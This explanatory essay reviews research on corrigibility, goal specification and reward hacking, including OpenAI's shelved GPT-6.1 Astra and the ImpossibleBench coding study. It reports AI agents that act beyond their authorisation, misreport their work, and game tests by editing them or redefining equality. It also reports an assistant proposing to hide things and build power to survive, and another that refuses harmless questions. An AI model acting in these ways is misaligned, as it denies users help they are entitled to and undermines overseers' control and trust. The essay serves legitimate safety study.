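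Ordinary software has the same problem. A spreadsheet that stores numbers to about fifteen digits will get the twentieth digit of a long calculation wrong. The error is tiny, but the programmer can't fix it by adjusting the formulas, because the program needs a different way of storing numbers. Harms imagines a similar case in which neural networks can come very close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. Developers with a nearly perfect agent would seem to be almost finished, but they would have to abandon neural networks and rebuild almost everything to take the last step.

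A small change to the system can also produce a large change in behaviour. In the debate, Harms said that nothing guarantees a small training step will have an equally small effect on what the agent does. A network may be unable to multiply three-digit numbers for most of its training before learning to. An agent also acts on its own earlier thoughts, so a slight change in one thought can affect everything that follows. Harms suggested that each update is more like knocking the marble, which may land closer to the bottom or fly out of the bowl.

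Christiano partly anticipated this in 2017, when he wrote that some small changes to a mind would undoubtedly lead to disaster, and that developers would have to design their systems to make such changes unlikely. So he presented the basin as something developers had to create, whereas Harms had relied on it as a property of the goal. Harms now says that steady progress through small adjustments would require an extra assumption, which he isn't confident is true.

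In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Gillen adds an objection about the agent's help. He recalls that Yudkowsky's original idea was an agent that somehow understands it may be flawed and keeps this doubt even as it becomes more confident about other things. Harms's agent needn't have this doubt. It accepts changes because it wants the principal to be in control. When it works with people on a new version of itself, it refrains from "fixing" that version to suit its own goal only because they don't want it to. Gillen sees this as a strong incentive to allow, or even encourage, certain mistakes by those people. To prevent this, Harms relies on the agent's aversion to manipulating its principal, so this aversion has to be right from the start.

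Given these objections, it no longer follows from a near miss that the developers' next attempt will be closer to the target. An agent that accepts shutdown does still give them another attempt, which an agent defending a nearly correct diamond goal would not. A reader who reviewed *0. CAST* similarly concluded that the advantage was weaker and less reliable than the image of a basin suggests, but still important. Gillen would still choose corrigibility over human values as a target, because success would leave people room to correct other mistakes, but he doubts that repeated testing and patching can produce corrigibility with current methods.

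### A formula with a minus sign

Harms had also tried to express corrigibility as a quantity that an agent could maximise, namely the principal's power. He defined a person's power as how much better things turn out, by that person's own values, when the person acts on those values rather than on somebody else's.

In a simplified version, a person's values are a function that gives each outcome a score, and their action reveals exactly one such function. The agent can bring about any outcome it likes. Its policy is a rule, f, that takes two inputs and returns an outcome. The first input is the person's real values, and the second is the values their action reveals. The formula is

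power = average over v and v′ of [v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))],

where v and v′ are drawn independently from a fixed range of possible values. In both terms the person's real values are v′, but v is used to score the outcome. In the first term the action reveals v, and in the second it reveals v′. Harms subtracted the second term to provide a baseline, so that if the agent did the same thing whatever the person's values and actions, the person's power would be zero.

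He expected an agent that maximised this formula to be obedient. To make the first term large, the agent has to produce outcomes that score well under v when the action reveals v. In the second term neither input reveals v, so he thought the agent couldn't do much to lower v's score. But the agent can compare its two inputs, which always match in the second term and match in the first only when v and v′ happen to be the same.

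An example with illustrative numbers, which aren't from Harms, shows what this allows. Suppose two value functions are equally likely. Each gives 1 to the outcome it ranks highest, 0 to the outcome the other ranks highest, and −10 to the ruin of everything. The table compares an agent that always obeys the revealed values with one that ruins everything when its two inputs match and obeys otherwise.

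| Policy | v and v′ are the same (half the cases) | v and v′ differ (half the cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey the revealed values | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Ruin everything if the inputs match, otherwise obey | −10 − (−10) = 0 | 1 − (−10) = 11 | 5.5 |

When v and v′ are the same, ruin doesn't change the agent's score, because it lowers both terms equally. When they differ, the agent gains from the first term by obeying and from the second by causing ruin, since subtracting −10 adds 10. Worse ruin scores even higher. If ruin were worth −100 instead of −10, the average would rise from 5.5 to 50.5.

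In reality, people's actions usually reflect their values, so the two inputs match and the agent ruins everything. It obeys only when they don't match, and those cases contribute to the average but would rarely occur. Harms wrote that an easy way for the agent to begin would be to make itself incorrigible.

The same arithmetic gives a different answer for a less capable agent that can see only the values revealed by people's actions. It can't tell whether its inputs match, so any ruin it causes lowers both terms by the same amount on average. Its best score is 0.5, which it gets by obeying. The formula would therefore appear to work on this agent, but would fail once the agent had learned enough to know people's values independently of their actions.

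Harms considered two repairs. One is to delete the second term, which removes the reward for ruin. In the example, always obeying then scores 1, while ruining everything when the inputs match scores −4.5. But Harms worried that if a person's instructions were unclear, the agent would pursue whatever most possible values had in common. If most of those values would benefit from the agent having more power, it might accumulate power until the person's wishes became clear. The other repair adds a third set of values to the second term, so that the agent gains nothing from comparing its inputs. That makes the formula more complicated, keeps the minus sign, and in Harms's view still doesn't capture what power means. He decided to keep the formula only as a cautionary tale.

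The formula had been public for about seventeen months. Harms had warned readers not to trust his mathematics and had said that the formula almost certainly didn't capture what he meant by corrigibility. Even so, none of the researchers who read his work seemed to notice that the formula rewarded ruin. Harms found the error himself while working on a toy problem at another researcher's request. He said that few people had examined the mathematics closely and that, as far as he knew, nobody else at MIRI had checked it seriously.

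Harms withdrew both the formula and the reassuring version of the basin claim. He also became more doubtful that developers could keep finding an agent's flaws without a much better theory of how minds work. He still holds that corrigibility is much simpler than human values, that a near miss is more likely to be recoverable, and that other top-level goals could undermine corrigibility. He still supports these claims with arguments alone, and has no experiment in which an agent trained to be corrigible became more so over time.

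Harms wrote a short formula for "keep the principal in control", but it specified a different goal, and neither he nor his readers noticed for more than a year. This failure doesn't directly refute the proposal, because Harms didn't intend developers to rely on the formula. He had already argued that training on examples might be more robust than trusting such mathematics. Christiano also doubted that anyone could specify corrigibility in a way that was both simple and useful to a program, and he didn't think such a specification was necessary. But a correct one-line formula would have been good evidence that corrigibility is a simple goal, at least in the language of mathematics.

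## The view that capability makes goals easier to specify

Harms tried to state a goal in mathematics, where nobody fills in omissions. A designer could instead write an ordinary sentence and give it to a language model, a neural network that has learned how people use words by training on a huge amount of human writing. On the optimistic view, a more capable model is better at working out what a short sentence leaves unsaid, so the designer has less to write.

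A trained model changes what counts as a simple goal because it is in effect an interpreter for English. Describing diamond in terms of pixels would take a long explanation, but the network has already learned much of it in training, so the designer can now just write "maximise the amount of diamond". The explanation still exists, spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read.

A language model may also cope better with an ontology shift than the agent whose model of the world was a list of atoms. Physics textbooks describe matter both as atoms and in quantum terms, and explain how the two descriptions fit together. So for past changes in physics, the training text already contains the translation that de Blanc tried to compute. For future changes, the model would have to extend the concept of diamond on its own, and its makers might not agree with the result.

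### What GPT-4 changed

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) makes the best-known case that language models should change people's minds. (He is not the Barnett who wrote with Gillen.) It discusses GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year, and human values, which are much harder to specify than diamond.

1. To specify human values, developers need a function they can consult, one that tells good outcomes from bad about as reliably as an ordinary person.
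2. MIRI's researchers expected this function to be hard to build, quite apart from the difficulty of making an AI system care about it.
3. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to moral questions and generally does what its users mean, and people can read its answers.
4. Developers are therefore on the way to having the function, and MIRI's researchers should conclude that this part of the problem is easier than they thought.

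The third premise requires the system to answer honestly, because a system that understood human values but lied about them or kept silent would be useless as a specification. Matthew Barnett claims only that developers can ask a model like GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and use the answer, not that GPT-4 cares about human values.

The reply from MIRI's side starts somewhere else.

1. A sufficiently capable AI system will work out what people want.
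2. Knowing what people want doesn't make a system want it too.
3. Nobody knows how to make a powerful system pursue a chosen goal, whatever the goal is.
4. GPT-4's good answers therefore leave most of the problem where it was.

Matthew Barnett quotes Soares, who had long held that most of the difficulty lies in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all. Soares remembered people arguing that of course an AI system could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, and that the hard part was making it care. MIRI's 2017 research agenda makes the same point by noting that people don't give up birth control when they learn how natural selection works.

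Matthew Barnett accepts that understanding a goal is different from pursuing it. The two sides disagree about his second premise, that MIRI treated specification as a hard problem of its own. He has good evidence that it did. The same research agenda calls it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. In his talk about the broom, Soares treated choosing the right objective and getting the machine to pursue it as separate tasks. Yudkowsky's diamond problem also calls for a formula, which would make little sense if the only hard part were getting the machine to care about the goal.

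MIRI's supporters often quote the title of an essay by Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, "The genie knows, but doesn't care." Matthew Barnett points out that the genie cares a great deal about the goal it was given and pursues it exactly, but doesn't care what its makers meant by it. The fault is in the specification, so the essay supports his reading. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language this well before it could match people at science in general. Barnett guesses that they had expected this skill to arrive too late to help.

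In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish without keeping her safe. Matthew Barnett takes the lesson to be that a good wish would have to contain every judgement the wisher would make. According to a reader who reviewed Barnett's post, Yudkowsky later added a note saying that the essay was about how much information human values contain, and was not a parable about AI. If that is the point, GPT-4 doesn't refute it, because an enormous network that captures human values is a very long description of them, though it does mean that nobody has to write the description by hand.

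A second disagreement is about the standard "about as reliably as an ordinary person". Ordinary judgement works well on the plans that ordinary people come up with, but an agent that searches much more widely may find plans that the judge approves by mistake, and better judges might or might not keep up. Matthew Barnett considered this objection and replied that a higher standard would be unreasonable, and inconsistent with what MIRI had asked for in its essays. His reply is fair as a point about what MIRI once believed, but it doesn't establish whether a judge of human quality is good enough for a superhuman agent.

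A year later, Matthew Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated his main point. Around 2015, he wrote, many people expected an AI system to follow its stated goal literally and to an extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended. This claim is broader than his original argument, which needed only a model that judges outcomes well when asked. The restated claim is about what models do, so it covers instilling a goal as well as specifying it. If a chatbot says it wouldn't mind being switched off, that shows it can give the polite answer, but testing its behaviour requires giving it a way to prevent the shutdown and then trying to switch it off.

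### One principle against a list

If a capable model fills in what a sentence omits, training it on one broad sentence should work about as well as training it on a detailed list. Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023).

In Constitutional AI, a language model does some of the rating that people would otherwise do, following a written list of principles. According to *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the method's main attraction is that people can read and understand the principles, whereas the values a model learns from large numbers of human ratings remain implicit.

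In the experiment, a model with 6.4 billion parameters (adjustable values) wrote two answers to each question. A second model, with 175 billion parameters, was given both answers and a principle, and judged which answer fitted the principle better. The researchers used these judgements to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score, and then used the scores as the reward for training an assistant.

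The detailed version had twenty principles, four for each of five traits: a stated desire for power; a stated desire for self-preservation; a stated desire for self-replication; a taste for risk; and insistence on having an identity. The general version had a single idea, "do what's best for humanity", in nine wordings that the researchers picked from at random. Some wordings were less general. One was a question about which answer showed that the AI put the good of humanity above its own interests, which comes close to naming the traits in the test.

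The researchers then tested the preference models on nine sets of about 1,000 multiple-choice questions about these traits and closely related ones, and counted how often each model scored the safe answer above the risky one. At 175 billion parameters, the model trained on the general principle did reasonably well on most sets and nearly matched the detailed version on some. It did worst on identity, where it preferred the safe answer almost 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers suggest that an AI's sense of identity may be too loosely connected to the good of humanity for the principle to cover it.

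Kundu and colleagues trained preference models with 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters. On these traits, the general principle appeared to work only at the largest size. The detailed principles also worked much better at that size, although the 52-billion-parameter model could already handle a few of the simpler traits.

This result doesn't directly support the optimistic view, because the 175-billion-parameter model did all the judging. The smaller models were given good judgements and failed to learn from them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a smaller judge would have misunderstood the principle, which is what the argument from learned concepts predicts. It also included only one model size above the jump, so it provides little evidence about what happens as models grow further.

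Better evidence for the view comes from subjects that were not on the list. The researchers used 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed which was less harmful. The largest general-principle model identified ordinary harmful answers better than a model of the same size trained on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Even the smaller general-principle models did fairly well. As the detailed-principle models grew, they got worse at this task but better at spotting the five traits.

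The assistants showed a similar pattern. Anthropic's earlier constitution dealt mainly with ordinary harms such as toxic or illegal advice. The researchers asked an assistant trained on it what it would do if other people might take away something it needed to survive. It typically suggested hiding the thing, making allies and building up power. A second assistant, trained on the general principle and human ratings of helpfulness, typically answered that its role was to serve humanity and not to ensure its own survival. Crowdworkers found it as helpful as the first and nearly as harmless.

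Training on the general principle without the helpfulness ratings produced a worse assistant. After about 250 training steps, it became evasive and referred people to human experts instead of answering. Refusing to answer harmless questions isn't best for humanity, but the judgements it learned from all came from questions about dangerous traits. So the researchers had to add helpfulness by hand as a second objective.

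On a separate set of tests about advanced AI, the assistants trained on the general principle expressed less interest in power, wealth and survival than the other assistants did, but they scored about the same on questions about corrigibility.

All of these results concern what the models said. Kundu and colleagues don't claim that the models had desires, and they warn that more capable systems may be able to tell stated objectives from hidden ones. They also see a "potentially huge problem" in leaving the AI to decide what is good for humanity, because its interpretation will depend on its training text and will probably vary by language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that such a bias may be difficult to detect before a model is in use. These problems arise because a short goal leaves the network to supply the long part of the description, and nobody can read what the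 model takes the goal to mean.

Detailed principles still gave the researchers finer control over particular harms, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the choice as a trade-off. Developers can also shorten the list of principles. For *C3AI* (2025), researchers used 300 conversations to find the most informative of 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution, and trained a model on 15 of them. Those 15 include a broad principle called "Humanity First" and four separate principles about cultural sensitivity, so by their measure, at least, the broad principle didn't make the narrow ones redundant.

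### A limit that anyone can state

The assistants in these experiments only talked, so an agent that can run programs and use other people's services is a harder test. One limit on such an agent is easy to state: it should do what the user has authorised and ask before going further.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, it also described its actions inaccurately. Digital Trends reported that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe (*OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

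GPT-6.1 Astra had meanwhile become less prone to stopping before a task was finished, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. One possible explanation is that training for persistence taught the model to treat a missing permission as another obstacle. But OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause when it announced its decision.

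This case shows that a capable model can break a limit that takes one sentence to state. It doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the limit or understood it and broke it anyway. "Authorised" is a vague word. If a user asks an agent to repair a program, it's unclear whether they have also authorised it to install new software. A model can learn what the word means from its training text, but not what this particular user would permit.

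OpenAI's advice for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reflects this. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the company tells developers to specify the result they want and which decisions need the user's input. Its sample instructions also tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and to check before doing anything destructive. Neither "reasonable" nor "destructive" is defined, so developers rely on the model's judgement on both but still have to set limits on what it may do.

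Vague wording is harder to blame for the inaccurate reports, since "say what you did" leaves much less to interpret. The reports count against Matthew Barnett's restated claim, although he said only that models usually do what users intend. They don't count against his original claim, because another model, or even the same one, might have correctly judged that the user hadn't given permission.

GPT-6.1 Astra is also weak evidence that models get worse at this as they become more capable. OpenAI had reported in its safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But on a narrower test, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks on a target through the software or suppliers it depends on) in simulation, as Mint reported in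 *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, it scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. By OpenAI's account, one new model got better at respecting limits, the next got worse, and GPT-6.2 Astra returned roughly to GPT-6 Astra's level.

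Even this sequence may overstate OpenAI's progress. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. But OpenAI also changed its training from model to model, and it credits GPT-6 Astra's improvement to changes ranging from the text the model first learned from to the way it graded the model's behaviour. A fair test of the effect of capability would compare stronger and weaker models that had received the same training on the same limit, which a series of commercial releases doesn't do.

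## Do stronger agents exploit a fixed test of success more?

Some researchers have run more controlled comparisons, keeping the test of success the same while strengthening the agent or its training. They look for specification gaming. In a well-known example from a boat-racing game, the designers wanted the boat to follow the track, but it spun in circles collecting power-ups. As with the broom, a less capable agent might never have revealed the flaw.

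### Why almost every proxy has a loophole

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when designers can safely reward a proxy. They compared policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Write J_proxy(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under the proxy, and J_true(π) for the total under the true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

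J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

An agent that switched from policy π′ to policy π would raise its score but make the real outcome worse. If no two policies are related in this way, a higher score never comes with a worse outcome.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Rewarding only the attic is a hackable proxy, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom is safe, because any choice of rooms with a higher score is at least as good for the owner.

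But the proxy is safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher under the proxy, averaging 0.5 against 0, but it gives the owner only half a clean room on average instead of a whole one. Allowing random choices therefore makes the proxy hackable, although the reward hasn't changed.

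Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general rule. When an agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, and the true reward distinguishes between them, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

The reason is geometric. A policy corresponds to a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later occasions counting for less. This list is a point in a space with one dimension for each entry. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that action and adding the results gives the policy's value, so value rises steadily in one direction through the space, like height on an evenly sloping hillside. Unless the proxy and the true reward rise in exactly the same direction, there is always a small step from a point in the middle that increases the policy's value under one and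 decreases it under the other. An agent that can choose actions at random can change its frequencies by any small amount, so some policy matches the point that step reaches.

If the agent can choose from only a finite number of policies, the points are separate and the bad step may not land on any of them. Every true reward then has some useful unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this second result, which fails if all the points lie on a single line. It also extends the first result to agents that have the right reward but plan with an inaccurate model of the world. Such an agent may choose a plan that looks better in its model but is worse in reality. Better predictions should reduce the damage from such errors, but they don't fix a flawed reward.

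Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable if one judges the results by everything people value. This applies to a diamond agent even if its reward counts diamonds perfectly, because people also care about other things. The theorem doesn't apply if the judge cares only about diamonds.

The theorem also doesn't show whether stronger agents do worse. It proves that a bad pair of policies exists, but an agent might never encounter that pair in training. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only conflict involves an elaborate plan that scores badly under the proxy but happens to do great good. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its reward would rank that outcome too low.

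### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) also assumes that the agent keeps improving its score until it can't improve it any more. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so an agent can eventually increase one attribute only by reducing another.

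In their example, a website recommends content. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement because those are easier to measure.

The table gives illustrative numbers for the recommender, which starts with little revenue and engagement. No attribute can fall below zero, and the rewarded attributes rise together at the expense of the other two.

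| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Partly optimised | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimised | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A weak recommender that got stuck at the second stage would give its designers the best result possible. A stronger one would reach the last stage and leave them worse off than when they started.

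Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be much larger than this. If the agent's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also identified the two conditions that together guarantee the true total will eventually fall below any given level: any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds whichever optimisation method the agent uses.

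They also found two ways to avoid the loss. The first is for the agent to keep all the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in its score is a real gain. This requires the agent to know what the designers omitted, which was also the difficulty with penalising the broom for side effects. The second is for people to revise the proxy at regular intervals, rewarding whatever matters most at the time. This works if the agent wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't prevent the revisions. A more capable agent would make the last two conditions harder to meet.

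### Nine proxies in four simulations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used four simulations to test the link between capability and gaming directly. In the first, the agent drove some of the cars on a highway and simulated human drivers drove the rest. In the second, it set the level of social distancing during a COVID outbreak in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, it gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the fourth, it flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

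Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for these tasks. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and then measured the true reward.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall in larger models? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
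| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | – |
| COVID | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting in place of points | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The third proxy shows how a sudden fall can happen. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller models let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, models stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway kept moving quickly, but the people in the stopped cars never got to work. Pan and colleagues call such a shift a phase transition. Testing only the smaller models would have given little warning of it.

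Model size was their main measure of capability, and it varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also tried three other measures, each in one simulation. Longer training on the Riverraid proxy for smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, though larger models had shown no such fall. More precise control of the cars left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing for COVID, which gave the agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly.

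A designer couldn't easily have spotted the bad proxies in advance by checking whether they correlated with the true reward. In most cases the correlation was strong and positive, even in the trained agents that were gaming the proxy. It was negative only for the proxy that replaced commuting time with speed.

These experiments are the clearest evidence that capability can make a fixed proxy worse, but the researchers chose the flaws themselves, so five failures out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail. Some of the failures are also debatable. The larger COVID models imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because strict rules without visible illness might cause unrest. In the diabetes simulation, the larger models reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which made them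 a bad choice only for a patient who cared most about cost.

The agents were also small networks that learned only from their reward. They had no way to discover that people dislike being stuck on a ramp, so Pan's result doesn't test the optimistic view.

### Optimising against a learned judge

Developers often train language models against a reward model, a model that has learned to score answers, like the preference models in Anthropic's experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimises against a reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its output the gold score. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion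 parameters, on most of those labels.

They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. To measure the amount of optimisation they used KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

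best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they turn into losses. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which the model reaches by choosing from about 147 answers. If it chooses from about 22,000 answers, d rises to 3 and the gain drops to 0.6, so the extra search makes the chosen answer worse on average.

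For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, the peak gain is about 1.1, at d ≈ 2.7. Beyond d ≈ 7.4, the model is worse than it was before training.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of a hundred, the top answer was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold score recovered. The curves are averages over many questions, so the gold score for a single question can go up and down.

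Ordinary noise in the proxy wouldn't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve around zero. The expected gold score of an answer with proxy score s is then

s × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

If the variance of the proxy's error equals the variance of true quality, half of any apparent gain is real. With this kind of error, choosing answers with higher proxy scores gives smaller gains than the scores suggest, but it never makes the answers worse on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true quality to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. A judge trained only on cases where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

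The results differ depending on whether the judge (the reward model) or the agent is stronger. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so people could optimise against them for longer and gain more. More training data for the judge also helped. In the best-of-n example, if a better judge reduced β from 0.2 to 0.15 and left α unchanged, the maximum gain would rise from 0.8 to about 1.07.

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size made little difference. The larger model started out better and so gained less, but both reached their best gold score at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This goes against the simple claim that bigger agents exploit a judge more. However, the researchers tested only two sizes, and they warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the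 judge deliberately, so the pattern might not hold for models that can.

Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. In those experiments, larger models relied less on simple features such as length, so in this respect extra size reduced the problem.

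Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. If the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the most that any agent can gain is

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't produce any guaranteed benefit and may do harm. More data raises the limit very slowly. If p is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 24 per cent. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, gains grew with the amount of data in the way the formula predicts.

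This bound assumes that the agent gets information about quality only from the comparisons. A language model that already has a lot of information about what people want might do better.

### Agents that know what the user wanted

Today's coding agents can often tell what a task is for, so researchers can check whether that knowledge stops them from gaming the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer was 2 but the altered test required 3. An agent that followed the instructions would fail the altered tests, so any pass was a sign of cheating.

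The agents could read and edit the tests, and had up to ten attempts. The main instructions told them not to modify the tests, to stop and report any test that was wrong, and not to write code just to pass. On altered tasks from SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 still cheated 54 per cent of the time when the tests contradicted each other, and 76 per cent when one expected value was wrong. On shorter, single-file problems with one wrong value, it cheated 2.9 per cent of the time.

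Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected result, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. The last two methods defeat the purpose of the rule against modifying tests without breaking it, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares expect from a capable agent given an imperfect rule.

More capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, but Anthropic's newer and more capable Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Zhong and colleagues measured cheating by how often a model passed, so a weak model that tried to cheat and failed would not be counted as cheating.

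The wording of the instructions had a large effect. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 92 per cent down to 1 per cent depending on the prompt. The strictest prompt reduced the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, only to 33 per cent. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, giving agents a set phrase for handing the problem to a person reduced GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Some of the gaming therefore came from poor specification, since better wording removed it. The rest continued under instructions that a human programmer would have found clear, which suggests that the developers hadn't fully instilled the goal of following instructions.

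Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but it also left the agents with less to learn from, and they did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

### Training against tests

Several 2026 studies link gaming more closely to reinforcement learning than to general ability. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four pairs of open models and finds that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 per cent. Telling a model not to exploit particular features of a task, or letting it give up, substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

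*Countdown-Code* (2026) follows individual models through training. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, gamed 4 per cent of a standard set of coding problems before the training and 41 per cent after fine-tuning on synthetic examples and reinforcement learning on a different task that it could game. Qwen3-8B, a similar general-purpose model, gamed 3 per cent after the fine-tuning and 17 per cent after the reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar trend in simple text-based games, where more reinforcement learning widened the gap between the visible reward and a hidden safety objective in models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Because the models were competent from the start, they settled on strategies that already earned reward and never discovered the safer ones.

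This training usually also makes models more capable, so comparing released models can't distinguish its effect from that of capability. It is a separate question whether a model rewarded this way ends up with the wrong top-level goal or only a bad habit.

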